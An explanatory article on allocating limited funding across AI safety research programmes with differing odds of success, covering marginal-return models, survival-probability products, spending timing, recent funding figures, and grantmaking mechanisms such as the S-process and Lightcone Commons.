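# Dividing limited money among AI safety research programmes with different odds of success

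## What a funder of AI safety research has to decide

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and preventing them from doing serious harm. Foundations, wealthy donors, governments and AI companies pay for it, and each has to choose among proposals with very different odds of success.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million left for the year and two applicants. The first wants to extend a method that already catches some kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. This will probably succeed, and success would make present systems somewhat safer. The second wants to develop a mathematical theory that would let engineers prove, before switching on a very powerful system, that it will not act against its operators. This will probably fail, but if it worked it might remove most of the danger. The foundation has to decide which applicant to fund. If the second has already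 worked on the theory for ten years with little progress, it also has to decide whether it should have stopped funding that work earlier.

A funder faces the same choice between whole programmes, which are lines of research that each have one aim and their own budget. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Researchers working on formal guarantees try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within stated limits. Agent foundations researchers study the theory of goal-directed reasoning, asking what it means for an agent to have a goal, keep it, or accept correction.

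Funders rank research lines like these. The largest funder in the field, Open Philanthropy (2025; renamed Coefficient Giving later that year), invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It starred its favourites and warned applicants that it would hold certain other topics to a high bar. Such a ranking could be based on several quantities, which don't always give the same order.

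### Odds, value and the next dollar

The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a programme that either reaches its aim or doesn't, this is p × V, where V is the value of the aim and p is the programme's success odds, meaning the probability that it reaches the aim at a stated level of funding. A funder learns very little from a "2% chance" without knowing whether it assumes $5 million or $500 million in funding.

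Expected value describes the whole programme, though, and the foundation with $10 million is only deciding about $10 million. What it needs is the marginal return, the good done by the next unit of money, as distinct from the average over all the money spent. If p(x) is the success odds at budget x, a further grant of size g is worth [p(x + g) − p(x)] × V. Here is an invented case, with value in arbitrary units:

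| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget already in place | $50 million | $50 million |
| Success odds at that budget | 60% | 2% |
| Value of the aim | 10 | 500 |
| Expected value | 6 | 10 |
| Success odds with $10 million more | 65% | 2.05% |
| Gain from the extra $10 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A is more likely to succeed, but B has the higher expected value and the better average return. The next $10 million should still go to A if it would raise B's odds only from 2% to 2.05%, because it would do twice as much good at A. If it would instead raise B's odds to 2.2%, the gain from funding B would be 1.0, twice the gain from funding A. The break-even point is 2.1%, so the decision depends on whether $10 million would raise B's odds by more or less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can observe directly. Knowing only that A is more likely to succeed than B is therefore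 almost no help in deciding where the grant should go.

(The example is also too clean. Real programmes produce partial results, and putting "somewhat safer models" and "most of the danger gone" on one scale of value is itself a contentious judgement.)

At least some funders accept both parts of this reasoning in principle. One fund's statement of method, *Our grantmaking process*, commits its grantmakers to asking how an applicant would use additional money, not just how cost-effective its existing work has been. It also endorses "hits-based giving", which means backing work that will quite likely fail if success would be valuable enough. The document compares this to the way a venture capital firm spreads its money over many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed.

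### Two meanings of "low odds"

So far "low odds" has meant that a programme is unlikely to work. People also use the phrase for a danger that humanity is unlikely to survive. A risk's survival probability is the chance that it does not end in catastrophe. Low odds of success count against a programme, other things equal, but a low survival probability can be a strong reason to spend money on a risk.

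When humanity must survive several independent risks, the same percentage-point improvement helps more on a risk with worse odds, because the survival probabilities multiply. Suppose there are two such risks, with survival probabilities of 10% and 80%, so the chance of surviving both is 8%. Suppose also that the budget can add five percentage points to either one. Spending it on the safer risk raises the chance of surviving both to 10% × 85% = 8.5%. Spending it on the more dangerous risk raises that chance to 15% × 80% = 12%, a gain eight times as large.

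Elga et al. (2025), in the journal *Cognition*, set up the problem in general form. Each risk i has a baseline survival probability sᵢ and an addressability aᵢ, which is how far the chance of disaster would fall if the whole budget went to that risk. The decision-maker chooses each risk's share of the budget, vᵢ, to maximise the product of all the terms (sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ). A risk with a survival probability of 5% and an addressability of zero should get nothing, but if the whole budget would raise that probability by even a few percentage points, the risk may deserve most of the money.

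Funding decisions are difficult when the odds of survival and the odds of research success both look low. Someone who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI will often think, for much the same reasons, that most research programmes aimed at the problem will fail. The first belief is a reason to fund the research and the second is a reason not to. Which reason is stronger depends on how many percentage points a grant would add to the chance of survival, after accounting for the chance that the programme fails.

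These probabilities are easy to confuse when people speak loosely. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, explained the organisation's early interest in AI safety as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He most naturally means the chance that AI would turn out to shape everything. That chance is separate from any programme's odds of success and from the probability of surviving any risk, and a funder could think it low while being quite optimistic about the other two.

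### The money in late 2026

AI safety budgets were tiny until recently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from donors in the effective altruism movement in 2019. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a guess of less than $5 billion for all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026.

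Much of that total is very new. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient supplied privately. The higher figure may include policy work, which the published one doesn't mention.

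Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in November 2025, according to Observer. Smith reported that Coefficient was on track in September 2026 to give away $2 billion that year across all its causes. At that rate, $10 billion would last roughly five years, not counting investment gains or money from other donors. Donors outside Good Ventures contributed more than $200 million in 2025, over twice the previous year's amount, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

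No other grantmaker is close in size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. Bigger institutions with broader remits are entering the field. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists "AI model safety" as one of four focus areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing combined.

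These sums exclude the safety teams inside AI companies, for which good numbers are hard to find. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four companies contributed about $32 million a year, based on guesses about team size and salary. It listed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as having 164 employees. Anthropic had 5,300 in November 2026, so the estimate is too outdated to use today.

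People also expect much of the next money to come from Anthropic, which listed its shares in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company committed a further 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Counting a scheme that matches employees' donations, roughly 20% of the company's shares will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

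No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety research. Anthropic's suggested uses for its fund include large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. The company keeps its own safety research in-house, on the grounds that the research has commercial as well as public value. Global health and animal welfare charities are also seeking money from the same donors. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

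The most widely quoted projection comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. If 5% of those donations went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year, well above what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the projection assumed that both companies would list in 2026, and OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

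### Money, researchers or judges

With sums like these, funders mostly say that money is no longer what the field lacks. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time as of March 2026. Hazell calls this a low-confidence figure from twenty minutes' work. If it is right, $1 billion a year comes to between $17 million and $33 million per person. During two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left too long in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told prospective applicants that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year.

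These accounts come from people who want to recruit grantmakers, and they are not independent of each other. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and Hazell had just left Coefficient for another funder. Still, the admission that decent proposals went unread deserves some weight, because it is unflattering to a funder.

In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, writing as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. But when the team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. That suggests a shortage of researchers and founders, which more grantmakers would only partly fix. Coefficient Giving now sees a similar shortage across the field, with more promising projects than people to work on them. Asterisk's *What should we do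 about all this AI money?* raises the concern that the new wealth will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it.

The answer matters especially for programmes that are unlikely to succeed. If money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, the main loss from continuing to fund such a programme is the work its staff would otherwise do. That loss is large for an interpretability researcher who could move to a better project next month, but close to zero for a mathematician who would leave the field if agent foundations lost its funding. Ending the mathematician's grant would save only money that might have gone unspent anyway.

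A shortage of reviewers, by contrast, favours large grants to teams the funder already knows, because one big grant takes far fewer hours of review per dollar than fifty small ones. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Small, unusual programmes, whose odds take longest to judge, may lose out for reasons unrelated to those odds. Hazell repeats Berger's example of a grant that a funder could miss this way: $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes cohorts of around 100 researchers. The example was chosen because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how the typical small grant turned out.

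A funder also can't count on money staying plentiful. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price before climbing to 45% above it by early December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. A programme that needs ten years of steady support is more exposed to such swings than a one-year project.

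A funder needs evidence on three questions. The first is where the next dollar, or the next hour of a reviewer's time, does the most good, since the programme most likely to succeed may be the one where more money or time adds least. The second is when to stop funding a programme with a poor record, if stopping would disperse a team that money could not quickly reassemble. The third is how the choice changes when the risks are linked, so that surviving one is worth little without surviving the rest.

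## Models of marginal returns for separate programmes

The simplest version of the funder's problem assumes that success in one programme changes neither the odds nor the value of success in the others, and that the total value is the sum of the values of the programmes that succeed. Economists' standard rule for dividing a budget in this case uses the odds of success only to work out how much expected value another dollar would add in each programme.

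### Equal marginal returns

Let Vᵢ be the value of achieving programme i's aim, and pᵢ(xᵢ) its probability of success with a budget of xᵢ. The funder wants to maximise the sum of Vᵢ × pᵢ(xᵢ) over all programmes. If the last dollar in one programme adds less to this sum than it would in another, moving it would raise the total. At the best division, therefore, every programme that receives money has the same marginal return, and a programme whose first dollar would add less than that gets nothing.

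That common return is the funder's bar. It falls as the budget grows, so a programme that should get nothing from a $10 million budget can merit several million if the budget is $20 million.

Suppose two invented programmes, A and B, have aims of equal value. Given x million dollars, each succeeds with probability q(1 − e^(−x/5)), where q, the probability of success with unlimited money, is 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B. The marginal return is (q/5)e^(−x/5), so at the start A gains 12 percentage points per million and B gains 1. B should get nothing until A's rate has also fallen to 1, which happens when A has $12.4 million (5 × ln 12). After that, splitting each further dollar equally keeps the two rates equal. Out of $20 million, A gets $16.2 million and B gets $3.8 million.

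| Division of $20 million | A's odds | B's odds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 58.9% | 0% | 0.589 |
| $16.2 million to A, $3.8 million to B | 57.7% | 2.7% | 0.603 |
| $10 million each | 51.9% | 4.3% | 0.562 |

Backing only the likelier programme is nearly as good as the best division and clearly better than an even split. Leaving B out can't lose much here, because B's chance of success never exceeds 5%, however much anyone spends. But if B's aim is worth 12 times as much as A's, the first dollar does as much good in B as in A, and an even split is best, although A is still 12 times as likely to succeed.

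Where the next $1 million should go also depends on what other donors have given. If they have already given A $15 million, another $1 million would raise A's odds of success by 0.54 percentage points, while giving it to B would raise B's odds by 0.91 points. The money should therefore go to B, even though A's odds are already 57% and B's are zero.

All this depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a third programme, equally valuable if it succeeds, needs an $8 million laboratory before it can start, and then has a 20% chance of success. The first dollar spent on it adds no chance of success, so a funder who allocates money one dollar at a time will never start it. But spending $8 million on the laboratory and $12 million on A gives 0.75 expected successes, compared with 0.60 for the best division between A and B. When a programme has a minimum size, the funder has to compare whole blocks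 of spending rather than single dollars.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The formula for A and B requires knowing the ceiling on each programme's odds and how fast the odds approach it as funding grows. Nobody knows either for agent foundations or formal guarantees. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used a cruder curve for problems whose difficulty is almost entirely unknown.

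This approach treats the cost of a solution as uncertain. Someone with very little idea how hard a problem is will spread their guesses over several orders of magnitude. For example, they might think a solution could cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. There are three such ranges, so spending $100 million gives a one in three chance of success, and $1 billion gives two in three. Each doubling adds ten percentage points. The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, and the marginal return is proportional to 1/x. Here x is all the money the problem will receive before anyone needs the answer, including later spending by others.

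Another million dollars adds about 0.7 percentage points if the total will be $20 million, but about 0.014 points if it will be $1 billion.

Opinions about difficulty matter much less than this. Cotton-Barratt points out that spreading the guesses over six orders of magnitude instead of three only halves the marginal return. So if a programme's guesses are spread twice as widely, but it will get a tenth of the money, it is five times as good a place for the next dollar. Difficulty also has only a moderate effect on how to divide a fresh budget. With $300 million for two problems of equal value, either of which might be solved for as little as $10 million, the best division is $200 million for the problem with three orders of magnitude and $100 million for the problem with six, which gives them a 43% and 17% chance of success.

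The choice of curve matters most for programmes that already have plenty of money. Raising A's budget from $15 million to $30 million cuts its marginal return to a twentieth, whereas doubling a budget under logarithmic returns only halves it. Cotton-Barratt warns that the results depend quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption, and that anyone with a better idea of a problem's difficulty should model it directly.

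Someone who says a programme has low odds may mean that a solution would be expensive, which the logarithmic curve handles, or that the idea is wrong and no sum would be enough. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that some amount of money would be enough, the marginal return at every budget is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A person who calls agent foundations hopeless probably means that no sum would be enough, a possibility that a spread of possible costs leaves out.

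### Spending now or later

Cotton-Barratt's main use for the logarithmic curve was a question about time. The paper compares safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years of 2015 (S, for soon) with work for a world in which it arrives in the fifty years after that (L, for later). An extra unit of work on S is worth the following multiple of a unit on L:

[p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

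In this formula, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work its problem will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave median guesses that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. By these guesses, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), because the shortage of time to work on it outweighed its lower probability.

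This calculation ignores that work done today may attract more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which both fields grow exponentially and a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost when the answer is needed. The deadline then no longer matters, and the result depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was three times as much for the later scenario, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and shifts the result in favour of later work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two extremes.

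Neither number deserves much weight. Apart from the probabilities, each input rests on only five guesses, from people who had not discussed them. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the direct calculation gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The estimates still support the weaker conclusion that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project for one scenario will often beat an ordinary project for the other. The inputs are also eleven years old. Somebody who now thinks the early scenario is as likely as the later one would replace 0.22 with 1 and get 15, though they would also have to revise the spending ratio.

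Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid work on unlikely scenarios for a bad reason. If a scenario has a 1% chance, in most of the other 99% of cases the chance will look in hindsight to have been zero, and twenty years of someone's career will look wasted. That would deter researchers from a long-shot programme even if its expected value were high.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked what share of its capital a funder should spend each year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across the board.) Their model has one funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies build AI, and saves the rest. The savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over a decade, because Cook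 and Corlouer expected new donors as well as investment gains. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness on the day it arrives.

The best average spending rates for 2022–2030 were roughly as follows. The hard cases with later arrival have ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures for them in different places.

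| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by between 1.55% (hard, AGI around 2050) and 39% (medium difficulty, AGI around 2030).

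For long-shot programmes, which correspond to the hard row, optimal spending is faster than in the other rows when AGI is close and slower when it is far away. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve, on which extra money barely changes the chance of success while preparedness is low. A funder with decades to spare can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but one with eight years has little to gain by waiting.

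In Cook and Corlouer's model, going from $40 million of starting capital to $400 million adds about 5 points to the measure of success (the probability of a good outcome, discounted for other catastrophes). Going from $400 million to $4 billion adds 22 points, and from $4 billion to $40 billion adds 35. Returns per dollar still fall, but more slowly than under logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in money would add the same amount.

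The exact percentages are fragile because they depend on the assumptions that returns to spending stay constant over the years and that there is always something further to fund, though of lower quality. The part of the model that covers last-minute spending, after a warning that AGI is near, also gives answers that depend on whether the user enters money in dollars or in millions. The main results assume no such spending, so this problem does not affect them. The funding forecast was soon out of date, since FTX, the company behind one of the foundations that the paper names as crucial, collapsed within weeks of publication. The general advice to spend faster has held up better, and at least one funder, Coefficient Giving, now does so. Its grants for 2026 should come to about a fifth of its main backer's capital.

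Another reason not to hold the money too long is that much of the funding for AI safety would disappear if the leading AI companies crashed. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) opens with the question of how likely these companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One of the people Chen consulted reported an AI-generated estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that losing that funding might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth less if AI had stalled. If that's right, the risk of a crash is a weaker argument for spending early.

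Timing also matters inside AI companies, where the scarce resource is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. A regulator may move compute to safety until customers have lost 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period.

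Gan finds that safety's share should be largest, relative to the customers' share, near the beginning, because knowledge gained in month 2 protects the next sixteen months and there is almost nothing left to protect by month 17. Customers also give up less early on, when models are weaker and there is less compute to divide. If safety's share comes entirely from customers and is used early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

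Those drops combine the effects of more safety compute and earlier safety compute, so they overstate the effect of timing alone. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the same example, so the results depend on that group's judgements. They also depend heavily on the assumption in Gan's baseline that safety knowledge never loses value as models get stronger. If methods that work on the models of month 2 fail on those of month 15, the case for spending early is weaker.

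### How one fund puts the rule into practice

Funders rarely write down a curve of success odds against money. The closest thing in regular use is the S-process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where S stands for "simulation". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round goes like this:

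1. Tallinn, as the main funder, picks a group of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders.
2. Each recommender draws a marginal value curve for the applications they assess. The curve shows how much good the first dollar would do, how the value of further dollars falls, and the total at which more money would do no good at all.
3. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, the next slice of a recommender's money goes to the application whose next dollar that recommender values most, given everything the application has already received from the others.
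4. The recommenders look at the simulated grants, vote on which ones to discuss, argue about them, and redraw their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves. The most trusted recommender gets money first, until another recommender's next dollar looks just as good.
6. Tallinn makes any final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the rule of equal marginal returns in small increments. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar for an interpretability project at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $500,000, and values the first dollar for a theory project at 5. The theory project gets nothing from this recommender until the interpretability project has $250,000. If a colleague has already provided that $250,000, the theory project can receive money immediately. Funds can also take each other's grants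 into account in this way. In its 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) counted the grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had already decided on, to avoid funding the same need twice.

Because recommenders take turns, an application needs only one enthusiastic recommender, and the others' doubts don't count against it as they would in a simple average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is deliberate. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from twelve recommenders in three groups. One group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, an organisation that supports research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, while the second recommended $12,000 and the third nothing. A "synthetic" recommender, which averaged everybody's curves, also gave PIBBSS nothing, possibly because the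 enthusiasts had already filled the need before the synthetic recommender's turn.

This helps programmes with disputed odds, since a committee that needed a consensus would reject most of them. But the most enthusiastic of twelve people is also the most likely to have overestimated the programme. Discussion may catch some of these mistakes, but nobody can check the rest afterwards, because a value curve combines the odds of success, the worth of the aim and the applicant's ability to use money. Two recommenders could draw the same curve even if one put a project's odds at 5% and the other at 50%.

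The curves are also quick judgements. Mowshowitz (2025), who has repeatedly served as a recommender, admits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he didn't have time to investigate every promising application seriously, even after working well beyond the required hours. The algorithm can make such judgements consistent with one another but can't make them better informed.

Habryka (2026) opened the method to other donors through *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where anyone giving away more than $100,000 a year can join a quarterly round. Donors can rank projects directly, or rank evaluators, whose choices then determine where the money goes. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The grants for that round are now decided. The Survival and Flourishing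 Fund expected to give out another $20–40 million in its own 2026 rounds. Both amounts are small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget, so the most explicit version of the rule applies to a small part of the field's money.

### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned a model meant to replace some of this judgement with arithmetic. It compares schemes for bringing people into AI safety research, such as student groups and conference workshops, and measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is in effect a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less, depending on the kind of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. If an hour of a doctoral student's time is worth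 half a scientist's, the student is 1.2 times as able as the standard and the topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness, a year of that student's work counts as 0.5 × 1.2 × 2 = 1.2 units. A scheme's benefit is the expected number of units with the scheme minus the expected number without it.

Atlas, a $9 million scheme for students, came out at 4.7 research years per million dollars, and student groups at 140. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, came out at 3,300, and a $5,200 social event at the same conference at 29,000, about 6,000 times the figure for Atlas. A funder who took the ranking literally would fund only social events.

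These figures are averages, and spending $9 million on conference socials would not yield the same return per dollar. The model allows one estimate of marginal returns, for the workshop's prize money. The workshop cost $110,000 and yielded 360 research years. A hypothetical version with $75,000 less in prize money would have yielded 250. The extra $75,000 therefore bought 110 research years, or about 1,470 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average.

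Timing also has a large effect. The modellers value a research year 20% less for each year of delay, so one research year now is worth about six research years eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. They chose this rate because young research fields tend to grow exponentially, so early work can multiply. Someone who thinks safety research will become more useful once stronger AI models exist would give later research years more weight, and would therefore rate student programmes more highly.

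The modellers say they ignore interactions between programmes, threshold effects, diffuse effects and the benefits of learning. The model gives no value to work by politicians and lobbyists, and it doesn't include odds of success. A year spent on a doomed research line therefore counts in full unless someone has lowered its "relevance" weight. That may not matter when comparing two ways of recruiting interpretability researchers, but when comparing interpretability with agent foundations, it puts the entire disagreement into a single weight that somebody has to guess.

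### Several funders at once

The marginal return on a donation depends on what other funders will give, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose a small donor gives programme A $1 million that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have provided. A's budget does not change, but Coefficient has $1 million more to spend, so the donor's contribution is whatever Coefficient does with that money. Coefficient might fund the next project on its list, in which case the donor has paid for that project without choosing it. If Coefficient's staff have no time to assess another project, the money may go unspent.

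This is not a problem for funders who agree on everything. If two funders with $10 million each accept the odds and values in the example of A and B, they will end up with $16.2 million in A and $3.8 million in B whichever of them gives first, provided the second can see what the first has funded. Problems arise when their values differ. Suppose both rank A highest, but each has a second choice that the other thinks worthless. Whoever pays for A has less left for its second choice, so each would like the other to pay and has a reason to understate its interest in A. If both hold out, A gets nothing for a year even though both rank it first. Lightcone Commons contrasts charity, where the advantage lies in giving last, with business investment, where going first buys the largest share of the company.

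The platform splits a project's cost among the funders who want it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one funder brings $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a project to have at least $100,000, they pay about $67,000 and $33,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should have $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, argues that participants can game this only in ways that others would notice. There still seems to be a gap, because a funder could reduce its share by making some of its grants elsewhere. Lightcone Commons claims only that the method is "good enough".

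Other remedies make a funder's promise conditional on what others give. Tallinn offered the platform's first round $10 million if other funders matched it. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made about $9.7 million of its recommended grants depend on donations from elsewhere.

Repayment addresses delays more directly. On Lightcone Commons, a donor can give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project also does well in the next full round, the first $10,000 of its funding goes back into that person's budget. A commenter on *when you donate can matter more than where* suggested that Coefficient Giving could do the same, using part of a large grant to reimburse the small funder who backed the project earlier. Small funders would then have good reason to support projects that Coefficient was likely to want. This would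 get money to promising work sooner, but it would do little for a long-shot programme that no large funder is likely to take over.

A lack of funding is also ambiguous evidence about a programme's marginal returns. A logarithmic model assigns high marginal returns to a programme with little money, but other funders may have considered the programme and rejected it for good reasons. Mowshowitz warns in his 2025 guide that the obvious opportunities still short of money are the ones that others chose not to fund fully. He advises giving where the donor knows why others haven't, for instance because they have never heard of the project.

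Mowshowitz also objects to asking only what one more dollar can do. Suppose a research group has one excellent project and several mediocre ones. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, the group does best by spending its reserves on the mediocre projects and announcing that the excellent one is about to close. A group that funds its best project first has only mediocre ones left to offer donors, so it raises less. A donor who insists on being the "funder of last resort" rewards the first strategy and leaves other donors to pay for the rest. Mowshowitz regards this as defecting, and wants donors to pay for some past achievements as well as future plans. This might especially help programmes with poor odds, since people would have more reason to attempt something that will probably fail.

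This is a good argument against treating other people's behaviour as fixed, but a weaker one against using marginal returns. A funder with a known policy changes how applicants budget and how other funders respond, and those changes are part of the effect of its next dollar. A funder that counted them would sometimes pay for a project that would have survived anyway. It would still have little reason to add money where money no longer helps. Mowshowitz seems to agree, since the same guide leaves out, without comment, organisations that would make poor use of extra donations.

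## Models in which every risk must be survived

The rule of equal marginal returns adds up the values of the programmes that succeed. This fails when the aim is human survival and any one of several catastrophes could end it. Survival is then a conjunctive objective, meaning that it requires getting through every risk, so success against one is worth little unless humanity also gets through the others.

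Even if the risks are statistically independent, the value of reducing one depends on the chance of surviving the others, because the survival probabilities multiply. If work on one risk raises the chance of surviving it from 20% to 35%, each percentage point gained on another risk becomes worth 75% more. In the additive model, progress in one programme never makes another more valuable.

### Ranking risks by survival and addressability

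*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) solves the problem exactly for a simple case. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths maximise the product of the terms sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, where sᵢ is the probability of surviving risk i without the money, aᵢ is the risk's addressability, and vᵢ is the amount spent on it out of a budget T. The risks are independent, and the budget is too small to eliminate any of them.

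Doubling any factor in a product doubles the product, so the effect of a dollar depends on the proportion by which it raises a factor. Another dollar on risk i raises its factor by the proportion aᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ). Dividing top and bottom by aᵢ gives 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ), where cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ. Elga and colleagues call cᵢ the risk's "complacency". It is the amount of money that would double the survival probability if each dollar kept having the same effect.

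The first dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. As that risk receives money, cᵢ + vᵢ rises until it matches the next-lowest ratio, and each further dollar is then split equally between the two risks. Other risks are added to the split in the same way until the budget runs out.

To write this as a formula, number the risks from the lowest ratio upwards and let c̄ₖ be the average ratio of the first k. If the budget covers k risks, each of them gets

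vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ₖ − cᵢ)

and the rest get nothing. The right k is the largest one for which the formula still gives risk k a positive amount. So the funder starts from an equal split among the funded risks, then moves money towards those with below-average ratios.

Here is an invented case with three risks:

| Survival probability without the money | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points that the whole budget would add | 20 | 33.3 | 10 |
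| Ratio s/a, in budgets | 1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Best share of the budget | 75% | 25% | 0% |

With two risks funded, the average ratio is 1.25, so the risk with a 20% chance of survival gets 0.5 + 1.25 − 1 = 0.75 of the budget and the 50% risk gets 0.5 + 1.25 − 1.5 = 0.25. Funding all three would give the 80% risk a negative amount, so it gets nothing. Humanity's chance of surviving all three risks rises from 8% to 35% × 58.3% × 80% = 16.3%.

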